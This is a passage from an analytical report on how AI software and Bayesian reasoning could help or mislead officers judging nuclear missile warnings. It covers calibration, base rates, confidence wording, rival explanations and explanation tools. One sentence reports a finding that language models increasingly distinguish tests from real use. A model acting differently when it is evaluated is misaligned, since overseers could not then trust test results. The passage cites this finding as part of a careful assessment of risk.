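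The American warning system has nevertheless had a base rate built into its rules. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the Cold War procedure, drawing on Bruce Blair's account. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (reports about the enemy's intentions and preparations). Positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence already supplied one, so a positive sign from either satellites or radars was enough for high confidence.

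Bayes' rule makes that procedure more defensible than it sounds. In the table, a single infrared alarm in a crisis and two independent sensors in peacetime both give a 91% probability of attack. But this assumes the crisis has made an attack 1,000 times likelier. If it has made one only ten times likelier, the same alarm gives a 9% probability, and NORAD would have described it in the same words.

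NORAD also worried that saboteurs might cause an unexplained sensor failure, so in a crisis it counted the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Suppose a sensor fails in half of all real attacks and in one harmless event out of 1,000. A failure then multiplies the odds by 500. At a base rate of one in 10,000, that gives about 5%, far less than the 91% from an actual infrared alarm. (Russian practice had a partial parallel. According to sources that Barrett and colleagues cite, Russia's system could declare a missile attack on radar data alone, though with somewhat stricter criteria and longer tracking.)

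Software would make the base rate harder to find. A fusion program that takes intelligence reports as input may have learned to raise its scores when relations are bad. An officer who sees "91%" and knows there is a crisis may then raise the figure again. If she multiplies the odds by the same factor of 1,000 that the program has already applied, she reaches 99.99% without any new evidence.

The program should therefore report how strongly the sensor evidence favours an attack, and people should supply the base rate. A warning officer has no time to estimate one during an alarm, so the intelligence staff could set a range before each shift, with NORAD's commander approving it and recording any change. The display would then show the probability of an attack at both ends of the range, such as "1% on the peacetime rate, 91% on the crisis rate". Even a range that wide would be useful, because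 it would show commanders that the sensor evidence had not settled the matter and that the probability depended on their reading of the politics. An officer could also dispute the base rate without having to dispute the satellite data.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief, despite the objection that a unique event has no frequency and any number is therefore a guess. It concedes that the figures "may be fuzzy" because there is so little evidence behind them. This uncertainty gives the higher estimates more influence. Someone who thinks base rates of one in 10 million and one in 10,000 are equally plausible has to conclude, after one alarm, that an attack is 83% likely, because the alarm itself is evidence for the higher rate. She would be relying on the more frightening guess without noticing it. Showing the result for each rate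 separately avoids this.

A government's estimate can also reinforce itself. If one side puts forces on alert because it expects an attack, the other side's intelligence staff will see the alert and raise their own base rate. If a named commander approves the number, someone at least has the job of asking whether the enemy's latest move was a response to something their own side did.

### Making scores match results

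Engineers can repair some of the faults in a model's score. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often such statements prove true. Among all the tracks that a well-calibrated model labels with 90% confidence, nine in ten labels are right. To measure it, testers sort a model's answers into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

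ECE = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where group g holds n_g of the N answers. Say a model labels 1,000 tracks. It scores 600 of them at 95% and gets 85% of those right, and scores 400 at 70% and gets 65% right. Its error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or eight percentage points.

Calibration error is nearly useless for rare events. If one event in 10 million is an attack, a program that always gives a 0% chance of attack has a calibration error of one in 10 million, but it misses every attack. Testers have to examine the few high scores separately from the rest and also measure the detection rate.

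The simplest repair is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw numbers by one constant, the temperature, and choose the value that best fits examples kept out of training. With a temperature of two, the earlier 99.8% becomes 95.3%. The label stays the same because dividing by a constant does not change which number is largest. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues tested a network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, and temperature scaling cut its calibration error from about 17 percentage points to about one.

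Even after calibration, a score depends on the share of missiles in the examples used to calibrate it. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier on a set in which half the tracks are missiles. A score of 99.9% then means odds of 999 to one. If the classifier instead faces the Space Force's mix of about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, the odds fall to 999 to 1,200, and a track with the same score is only 45% likely to be a missile. Engineers can correct for this with one multiplication, but only if they know the right ratio. Hayes, citing a video about the crews at Buckley, gives six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift. That would be hundreds a month, while Sodders' figures imply about five. A calibrated score means little until the Space Force says which count it uses.

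A second method is to train several networks from different random starting points and average their scores. The networks in such an ensemble tend to agree on inputs like their training examples and to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their scores is also informative. If four networks score a track at 99% and the fifth at 20%, the average is 83%, but an officer learns more from the disagreement than from the average.

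Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and gives a guarantee about the set. It works as follows.

1. Engineers collect examples with known labels that the model has not trained on.
2. For each example, they record how badly the model did, for instance as one minus the score it gave the correct label.
3. They sort these values. For a 95% guarantee with 99 examples, they take the 95th smallest as the cutoff.
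4. For a new track, the program lists every label whose value falls within the cutoff.

Conformal prediction can give an officer a list of possible labels for a track that contains the correct one at least 95% of the time, however badly the model was trained. The guarantee assumes that the new track and the examples used to calibrate the list are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. A list such as "ballistic missile or space launch" would give the officer a reason to look further, where a single label might not.

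The guarantee is an average over all tracks, and almost none of them are attacks, so a program could meet a 95% guarantee while getting every attack wrong. Engineers can instead calibrate each label separately, but each label then needs at least 19 examples of its own for a 95% guarantee, 99 for 99%, and 99,999 for an error rate of one in 100,000. They have no examples of a nuclear attack, so a program that met the guarantee for that label would have to include "attack" in every list it printed.

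The last group of methods looks for unfamiliar inputs. A program measures how far a new track lies from the training examples, usually in terms of the network's internal values, and flags any track beyond a set distance. These detectors can rate unfamiliar inputs as familiar. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on pictures of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image was of that collection. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the pictures of animals and vehicles.

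The table gives rough delays for a small network of the kind that sorts tracks. All of them fit easily within DIU's five seconds.

| Method | What the officer would see | Added delay | What engineers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A corrected percentage | Microseconds | Labelled examples like the live data |
| Ensemble of five | An average and the spread between models | Milliseconds | Five trained networks |
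| Conformal prediction | The labels that remain possible | Microseconds | Labelled examples from the same source as the live data |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | A flag or a distance | Milliseconds | A summary of the training data |

### No attacks to calibrate on

All four methods depend on examples, and nobody has sensor data from a real nuclear attack. The nearest substitutes are test launches and conventional missiles. Hayes notes that hundreds of missiles may fly in a day of a war such as the current one between the United States and Iran. Engineers can use these launches to check how well a model recognises a missile plume, but not to learn what hundreds of intercontinental missiles would look like while an enemy was also jamming radars and blinding satellites.

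Warning models have to be trained on simulated attacks, so a familiarity check can rate a false alarm as familiar and a real attack as unfamiliar. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI integrating all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of 1979 for a real one. If the AI had been trained on simulated attacks, the check would also have rated that one as entirely familiar. A real attack would differ from the simulations in ways their builders had not foreseen, and the check might well flag it as unfamiliar. An officer therefore cannot treat "unfamiliar" as "false". The flag is only a reason to set the model's score aside and go back to the separate sensor checks.

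Conditions also change after calibration. Suppose engineers use conformal prediction to draw a 95% interval around a missile's predicted impact point, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the real errors are twice as large as the simulated ones, the interval will contain the true point only 67% of the time, though the display will still read 95%. Statisticians can correct for a shift when they know how the new data differ from the old, or when they soon learn whether each prediction was right. Both corrections could work for peacetime false alarms, but neither is available for an attack.

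*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz et al., 2025) compared calibration methods on eight image tasks in which the test pictures differed from the training pictures in realistic ways. Recent methods designed for such shifts did not reliably beat simpler ones, and improving calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data. Ensembles were among the most effective methods, and they worked best with networks adapted from large pre-trained models. This supports using ensembles in warning software, but networks trained on the same simulator would share its mistakes. The researchers could measure how far calibration had slipped because they had labelled pictures from the changed conditions. A warning centre would have no labelled data from a real attack, so it could not measure this until one happened.

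False alarms are easier to study because peacetime provides thousands of harmless events, but testers need a great many of them to show that a false-alarm rate is very low. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without a false alarm, which takes almost four years at 6,500 events a month. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

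The trials also have to be independent, but an hour of interference from one cloud bank may produce dozens of related errors. The count restarts with every new version of the model. If the supplier updates it every three months, each version processes about 19,500 events, enough to show a false-alarm rate below one in 6,500. If the rate were at that limit and the base rate were one in 10,000, an alarm would be about 39% likely to be true, instead of 91%. Testers could build up the count faster by replaying recorded events through each new version, but the recordings would not include new kinds of interference.

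Strategic Command already uses statistics of this kind for its weapons. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes an instruction that bases the number of initial tests of a weapon on how precise the estimate must be. There must be enough later tests to detect a given decline from the year before. For the radio links between airborne command posts and missile silos, 99% connectivity counts as fully satisfactory. Demonstrating 99% takes about 300 trials without a failure, a thousandth of the number needed for the warning detector. Hayes says the instruction does not cover the reliability of AI algorithms.

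He also criticises Strategic Command for measuring how reliably crews receive and carry out a launch order but leaving that figure out when it calculates whether a weapon will reach its target. Commanders may then mistake a reliability figure for part of the process for one that covers all of it. An officer who reads a classifier's score for "missile" as the probability of an attack would be making a similar mistake.

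There have been no trials of detection in a real attack, so the rule of three sets no limit on the detection rate. Barrett and colleagues faced the same difficulty in estimating how likely leaders are to launch after a serious false warning. For a crisis, they had no past cases, so they treated every probability from zero to one as equally plausible. For calmer times they had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which lowers the average estimate from a half to a third. A supplier who claims 99% detection of nuclear attacks is reporting simulator results, and the display should show this.

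### Confidence from a language model

When a language model drafts an assessment, its confidence level usually appears as text, such as "I am 90% sure" or "this is very likely a launch". The model generates that phrase the same way as the rest of its answer, by predicting words. Developers can train it to choose such phrases more accurately, but the phrases are not calculated from a record of past results.

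The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, in 2025. Models had to give a confidence figure with each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 3% of the answers right and had a calibration error of 89 percentage points, on a stricter version of the measure above. Every model in the paper had an error above 70 points. The organisers had kept only questions that leading models got wrong, so the test was bound to make those models look overconfident, and much stronger models have since replaced them. But nobody chooses novel warnings to suit the model either, so good calibration on easy questions may not carry over to them.

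Models can also fail to learn from their own results. In a 2025 paper in *Memory & Cognition*, Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to predict their scores on several tasks and to estimate them again afterwards. In a game of identifying sketches, Google's Gemini got fewer than one of 20 right on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right. People were also overconfident at first, but they adjusted their estimates after playing.

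Part of the cause may be how developers grade models. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know". On such tests, a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that admits doubt. Graders could deduct points for confident errors, and a warning centre that commissions its own model could require this.

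Asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree in meaning gives a more useful signal. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that this catches many invented answers, because they tend to vary between attempts. It does not catch an error that the model repeats every time. If the model had been asked ten times about the Chinese ship, it might have named a different cargo each time, which this method would catch, or the same wrong cargo each time, which it would miss.

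A language model's stated confidence might match its accuracy throughout an exercise but not in a real alarm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. This finding concerns general-purpose models, so it applies more to software that writes assessments than to software that labels tracks. Warning centres would do better to ignore a language model's stated confidence and show the officer the sensor evidence behind the text.

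### What "high confidence" means

Officers pass confidence up the chain in words, and people can mean different odds by the same words. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

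American intelligence agencies now attach numbers to such words. Under a 2015 directive, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. The directive uses "confidence" separately, to describe the quality of the sources and reasoning, so an analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. It forbids analysts to put a likelihood word and a confidence level in the same sentence. In missile warning, "confidence" means something else, as the table shows.

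| Scale | Levels | Published numbers | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, likelihood | Seven, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" | 1–5% up to 95–99% | The chance of an event |
| US intelligence, confidence | Low, moderate, high | None | The quality of the evidence |
| UK intelligence, likelihood | Seven, from "remote chance" to "almost certain" | 0–5% up to 95–100%, with gaps between levels | The chance of an event |
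| Missile warning, in Global Zero (2020) | No, medium, high | None | The crew's first report, four minutes after launch |
| Missile warning, in Barrett and colleagues | Low, high | None | How many sensors agree; in a crisis, one is enough |

The confidence levels in missile warnings indicate how many sensors support the warning more than they indicate a probability. Four minutes after an intercontinental launch, radar cannot yet have detected anything, so a first report of "high" would have to rest on infrared alone or on infrared and intelligence. According to War on the Rocks, the option to launch under attack opens when the sensor data indicate "medium or high confidence". In the invented case above, a president would hear "high" from two agreeing sensors whether the probability was 91%, because the sensors were independent, or 9%, because they shared a fault.

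Colour ratings have the same defect, because "green" means different things for different systems. Hayes reports that in Strategic Command's warning instruction, a radar or infrared system is green when it covers at least 75% of a threat area. For theatre warning, green requires two satellites to cover the whole area, and for the radio links to the silos it means 99%. This matters to an officer who sees a green radar and no radar track. If the radar covered the whole area and never missed, the missing track would rule out an attack. If a quarter of the area is uncovered, and an attack is as likely to come through there as anywhere else, the missing track only cuts the odds of an attack to a quarter of what they were.

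Strategic Command's insistence on "unambiguous" warning does not help, because officers also need words for ambiguous warnings. Hayes thinks it is often misleading to design procedures on the assumption that information will be unambiguous, because in practice it is usually degraded. Writing numbers beside the words would be a start. Software should not choose the words by itself, because a 2024 study by Zhisheng Tang, Ke Shen and Mayank Kejriwal found that GPT-4 agreed with people on the numerical meaning of some probability words and disagreed on others.

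A usable report could fit on two lines: "Infrared alarm from two satellites. Detector's false alarms: under one in 100,000 peacetime events; never tested on an attack. Chance of attack: 1% using the peacetime rate, 91% using the crisis rate. Radar due in four minutes." An officer could read it aloud in about 20 seconds and challenge each figure separately.

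## Setting rival explanations beside the warning

A display that gives a 91% chance of attack leaves 9% for all other explanations. To check those explanations, an officer has to know what else could have caused the alarm and what her other instruments should show in each case. She has no time to work this out during an alarm, so the warning centre should list the possible causes and expected readings beforehand.

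### Seven rivals to "this is an attack"

The times in the table are measured from the launch, or from the alarm if there was no launch. They are estimates based on the earlier cases and flight times.

| Rival | What would separate it from an attack | When that could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or software fault | A second satellite or a direct sensor line shows no launch | About a minute |
| Exercise data on a live display | A test label, or sensors that detect nothing | Seconds with a label, about a minute without |
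| Space launch or missile test | An advance notice that fits the site and time; engines that burn for more than about five minutes; a predicted impact point that moves out to sea | Notice: before launch. Engines: minute six. Impact point: minutes eight to ten |
| Natural phenomenon, such as sunlit cloud or a wildfire | Heat that does not climb, or that a satellite at another angle does not detect | One to two minutes |
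| Tampering | Different readings on a line that bypasses the suspect system; a telephone call to the sensor's crew | One to three minutes |
| Accidental launch | Few missiles, all from one unit; an explanation from the other government | Number: about five minutes. Explanation: perhaps after impact |
| Limited strike | Few missiles and no more behind them; targets away from silos and the capital | Number: about five minutes, but more may follow. Targets: minute ten or later |

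If a submarine fires from close to the coast, an order given after minute four is too late to be useful, so only the checks that take a minute or two would help.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that someone has to look outside the sensor readings to reject exercise data. Notices of exercises and tests have limits too, because an attacker could announce a test as cover. In November 1983, NATO's Able Archer exercise rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet officials may have feared that it hid a real attack. Chatham House studies that exercise alongside the Soviet false alarm and the Norwegian rocket, partly to compare how the security environment affects such judgments. A notice should lower the estimated odds of an attack without ruling one out.

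Accidental launches and limited strikes pass every sensor check, because the missiles are real. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. The most useful evidence would come from the other government, which can be slow to provide it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to say so publicly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised launch, but a leader who receives such a message has to decide whether to believe it.

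During the Cold War, Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* discussed accidents, false alarms and attacks that a third party provokes out of mischief. Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that they would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory". A government with such forces would have time to wait for the slower observations in the table.

### Petrov's evidence as odds

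Once an officer has a rival in mind, she can ask how much likelier each clue is under one explanation than under the other. Take an invented version of Petrov's alarm. The satellite warning and the state of relations together make an attack ten times likelier than a fault, about the same as the 91% on the display. Suppose that five missiles are 30 times likelier under a fault than under a first strike, which should involve hundreds. Suppose also that a missing radar track is 20 times likelier under a fault. Each clue divides the odds of an attack:

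10 × 1/30 × 1/20 = 1/60.

The odds have gone from 10 to 1 in favor of an attack to 60 to 1 against, so the probability of an attack is now about 1.6%. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the fifth row, which combines two changes.

| What changes | Five missiles divide the odds by | No radar track divides them by | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 | 1 to 60 | 1.6% |
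| Radar could not have detected anything yet | 30 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Radar covers three quarters of the approach | 30 | 4 | 1 to 12 | 8% |
| One attack in ten is a limited strike | 7.7 | 20 | 1 to 15 | 6% |
| Limited strikes, and radar too early | 7.7 | 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| Both factors are three times too high | 10 | 6.7 | 1 to 6.7 | 13% |
| Starting odds are 100 to 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 to 6 | 14% |
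| Starting odds are 1 to 100 | 30 | 20 | 1 to 60,000 | 0.002% |

Timing makes one of the largest differences to the odds of an attack. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists the empty radar screens among Petrov's reasons for doubt. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview, he said he trusted radar more than the satellites. But if he reported before radar could have detected a missile, the empty screens were not yet evidence against an attack. The odds of an attack would then have been 1 to 3, and a one-in-four chance is far too high to dismiss.

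The clues may also not be independent. Multiplying the factors assumes that, in an attack, the number of missiles doesn't affect the chance that radar misses them. Hundreds of missiles from several bases would almost certainly cross some radar's view. Five from one base would fly close together, and if radar leaves a quarter of the approach uncovered, they might all pass through the gap. An officer who has counted five missiles should therefore give less weight to the missing radar track, dividing the odds by four instead of 20.

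The factor of 30 assumes that an attack would be a full first strike. If one attack in ten is a limited strike, and a limited strike is as likely as a fault to produce a warning of five missiles, then that warning is 0.9 × 1/30 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13 times as likely under an attack as under a fault. The factor favoring a fault falls from 30 to 7.7. Because "attack" covers several possibilities, an officer has to assess each one before combining them. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* uses a similar order, updating the underlying hypotheses first and then the chance of attack under each.

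Petrov put the chances at about even. If he had started from 10 to 1, his clues would have needed a combined factor of ten to reach even odds, much less than 600. These guesses are too rough for the calculation to settle whether an alarm is real, but it does show two officers which number they disagree about. The intelligence staff could estimate the factors before each shift, as they would the base rate. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* describes a precedent from the summer of 1967, when the agency applied Bayes' rule to recent crises in a mathematical simulation.

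### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies already teach analysts to compare rival explanations using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She removes evidence that does not help distinguish the hypotheses. She then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

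The scoring rule can favor a hypothesis with little support over one that fits most of the evidence. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a hypothesis that fits four items of evidence perfectly but scores −2 because it strongly conflicts with a fifth. A second hypothesis fits one item weakly and conflicts weakly with another, and the other three items have no bearing on it. It scores −1, so the method ranks it higher. The method also has no step for base rates, so a warning officer who used it would give "attack" the same score for the same evidence in peacetime as in a crisis.

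Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it. All received the same invented problem, in which a captured man belonged to one of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The trained analysts missed these by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained by 21. Random guesses would have missed by 33. The gap could easily be chance (p = 0.14), so the trial does not show that the training did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

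The trained analysts were much better at judging which traits were informative, but their final answers were no more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work and found a possible reason. Only three of the 25 trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. Nine of 25 trained analysts and eight of 24 untrained analysts chose the most probable tribe. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, so the trial partly measured how people depart from the method.

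The analysts were also fairly new, with 14 months' experience on average, and spent a morning or an afternoon on clues they knew to be true. A warning officer has less time and worse information. The older evidence is limited. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a 2008 study with 24 participants, people judged new evidence according to what they already believed. Dhami and colleagues report that the method reduced this bias only in people without experience as analysts.

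Two simple statistical corrections worked better than the training. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but came to 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from adding the second and third analysts, so a warning centre might have three officers each enter a probability of attack before hearing the others', and use a program to average them.

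When the same analysts had to say only whether the man was hostile or friendly, their probabilities added up to 95% and 98%. An officer who assigns a probability to each of seven rival explanations may overstate their total, so the display should first ask her whether this is an attack.

### Software that produces a rival

Explanations can also come from software. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the answer. If f is the classifier, x the track and d a measure of distance between tracks, a program looks for

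the x′ that makes d(x, x′) smallest, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

An officer might read, "The label would be 'space launch' if the engines had burned for 90 seconds longer." She would then know that the label depends on the burn time and could ask whether a cloud had hidden part of the burn. The smallest change that would switch the label can describe a track that no rocket could fly, so designers could limit the search to recorded launches.

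In 2022, Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne tested counterfactual explanations on 127 volunteers, who predicted what a simple AI system would decide. Counterfactuals made the predictions more accurate than no explanation did, but no more accurate than ordinary causal explanations, although participants found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. Participants also understood explanations about categories more readily than those about continuous quantities, which make up almost all of a missile track. In a 2023 study by Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew, seven therapists and ten laypeople assessed the movements of stroke survivors with help from an AI. Counterfactuals reduced their reliance on wrong AI outputs by 21% compared with explanations that highlighted important features. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the participants were not under time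 pressure.

Rival explanations could also come from the separate infrared and radar classifiers and the rule-based check described earlier. If these disagree, the officer knows which data to look at. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because systems built separately can still fail on the same cases. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran every version on a million test cases. At least two versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independent faults would have produced, because the programmers found the same cases difficult.

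Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin found in three experiments (2024) that people who always saw a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also less often when it was right. When people could choose when to ask another person for a second opinion, in some cases they relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. Opinions that agree with the AI create the opposite risk, that people follow it too readily, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats conformity as a cost to weigh against accuracy when several AIs give advice. Researchers who test such displays for warning centres should therefore count both kinds of mistake. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that splits an AI's advice by the type of data behind it, records "detrimental adherence", following the AI when it is wrong, and "detrimental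 override", rejecting it when it is right. If the software reports an attack, the first means accepting a false alarm and the second means dismissing a real attack.

A third approach assigns a model to argue against the warning. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a similar approach in 2024, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two language models argued for different answers, and the software marked which of their quotations really came from the story. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. In an earlier experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people wrote the arguments for right and wrong answers. The arguments did not help readers, but showing them selected passages from the text did. Both experiments suggest that an opposing argument is useful mainly for the evidence it points to.

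A model told to argue against every warning will object whether or not the attack is real, so its objection alone does not change the odds of an attack. Only a claim that the officer can check, such as "the second satellite detected no heat", can change them. Heading the argument "AI disagrees" would mislead her, so the display should say that the model was told to object.

### Evidence without a recommendation

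In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI" as an alternative to systems that start with an answer. It filters out unlikely options, then shows the evidence for and against whichever ones the person chooses to examine, and it need not recommend any of them. In missile warning, the officer would select "natural phenomenon" and see which readings fit sunlit cloud and which do not, then do the same for "attack".

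Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measure the evidence as

weight of evidence for h from clue x = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. This is the odds calculation in another form, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the factors. In base 10, the invented Petrov case starts at +1 for attack, loses 1.48 for the five missiles and 1.30 for the missing track, and ends at −1.78, which again gives odds of 1 to 60. Simply adding the weights also assumes that the clues are independent, so the earlier problem remains.

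Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and the last saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. When the model was wrong, 74% of answers in the group that saw the prediction matched it, against 53% in the group that saw evidence for all three prices. When the model was right, 18% of answers in the group that saw the prediction differed from it, against 24% in the group that saw evidence for all three prices. All the groups took about 18 minutes. In a follow-up in which participants explained their reasoning, everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose the wrong price for one house, where the evidence pointed strongly to that price.

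By these figures, showing evidence for every option avoids about 21 errors per 100 wrong predictions and causes about seven per 100 right ones, so it reduces total errors only if the software is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. At the peacetime base rate used earlier, 99% of attack alarms from infrared alone are false, and the display would clearly help. At the crisis rate only 9% are false, and the display would cause more errors than it prevented. Predicting house prices is a poor guide to missile warnings, and the two kinds of error are not equally serious, but the comparison shows why a display that does well in peacetime exercises could do badly in a crisis.

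Other tests have been less favourable. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) asked 375 people in five groups to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, with bonuses of up to £6 for accuracy. Participants who could press buttons to see the evidence for and against had the worst average score, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.154). They took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people without AI, and only 63% opened the evidence in every round. Le and colleagues showed the evidence by default, which may explain part of the difference in results between the studies. A warning display should also show it by default.

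*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared Miller's approach with conventional explanations in a study of people reporting illegal online content. The AI's mistakes reduced participants' accuracy less under Miller's approach. When the AI made no mistakes, they were right 82.0% of the time, against 86.7% with conventional explanations. That gap could be due to chance, but the study could not rule out a difference large enough to matter. Their median decision time was 236 seconds, against 204. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to images, which is closer to the task of reading satellite pictures. Its tool shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

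### Slow, invented and convenient rivals

The extra time in these studies, about 10 seconds in one and 32 in the other, is a large part of a two-minute crew report. Just reading seven rival explanations of ten words each takes about 17 seconds. Software could shorten the list by running the quick checks first and greying out any rival that fails one. It would also show the reading that ruled the rival out, so that the officer can object if the check was faulty. For a submarine-launched missile, even a short list might use up most of the one spare minute, so the officer should see only the results of the sensor checks.

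Software may also invent rival explanations, since a language model asked for another one will nearly always supply it, and a fluent account of a meteor shower could delay a true warning. The list should therefore stay fixed during an alarm unless a person adds to it. Every entry should name an observation that would prove it wrong and the minute when that observation is due. Each entry should also account for all the readings, which Lieutenant Tyler's explanation in 1941, an expected flight of B-17s, did not do. When software labels a track "space launch", the officer should see "attack" among the rival explanations.

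A leader could use the list to choose the explanation he prefers. One who wants to strike will notice that the warning centre cannot rule out an attack, and one who dreads the decision will settle on the satellite fault. Leaders can do the same with a single assessment by choosing whether to believe it. The warning centre can make this harder by telling the leader, along with the list, the odds of each explanation, which observation comes next, and how far each possible result would change those odds.

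An enemy could exploit the list too. If it learned that American officers treated five missiles as 30-to-1 evidence of a fault, it could begin an attack with five missiles aimed at the radars or the capital. Secrecy would help, but officers change posts and procedures leak. Commanders could instead treat a small number of missiles as a reason to delay a launch order, but not to delay less drastic precautions such as moving the president or sending up the airborne command post.

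## Whether a model's explanation of itself can be trusted in time

An officer weighing an attack against other explanations for a warning will want to know why the software chose its label. The answer helps her only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what caused the output, and if she can get and read it within a two-minute report. A faithful explanation is especially valuable when the label is wrong, because it gives her a reason to reject it.

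In a hypothetical case, a gas well catches fire near a missile field. A satellite records the fire's brightness once a second for a minute, and the brightness rises steeply for 20 seconds and then flickers. A neural network uses the brightness readings, the movement of the heat source and its location to label the fire "missile, 97%". The network gives the location far too much weight because nearly every bright source at that spot in its training data was a missile test. A faithful explanation would name the location, but the officer would still believe the label if the explanation pointed to the steep rise in brightness instead.

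### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image or signal that mattered most to the output. The slower way to make one is to blank out a part, run the network again and record how far the score falls. Sliding a five-second gap along the 60-second curve takes 56 extra runs. The faster way uses gradients, which measure how steeply the score responds to a small change. Grad-CAM, the best-known gradient method, needs one pass forwards through the network and one back. It computes

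map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ),

where Aₖ is the output of filter k in a late layer, laid out over the image, and αₖ is the average slope of the "missile" score with respect to that output.

On the satellite image, Grad-CAM would put a patch of colour over the dot, which the officer already knows is hot. The patch would also be coarse. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), which classifies photographs of hands, each cell of the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, while a distant plume may fill only one or two pixels. On the brightness curve, Grad-CAM would probably highlight the steep climb. Neither map could show how the location affected the model's output, because a heat map can only colour the inputs it is drawn over.

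Heat maps have been more useful to engineers than they would be to a crew. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for Relative Pose Estimation of a Non-Cooperative Spacecraft* (2021) applied Grad-CAM to thermal infrared images of a satellite after the network had misjudged its orientation by 180 degrees. The map mostly highlighted the solar panels, which look alike from both sides in infrared, and this supported what the researchers already suspected. *High-resolution and reliable automatic target recognition based on photonic ISAR imaging system* (2022) compared three kinds of map on radar images of targets. One kind produces only positive values, so a bright pixel may have counted for or against the label.

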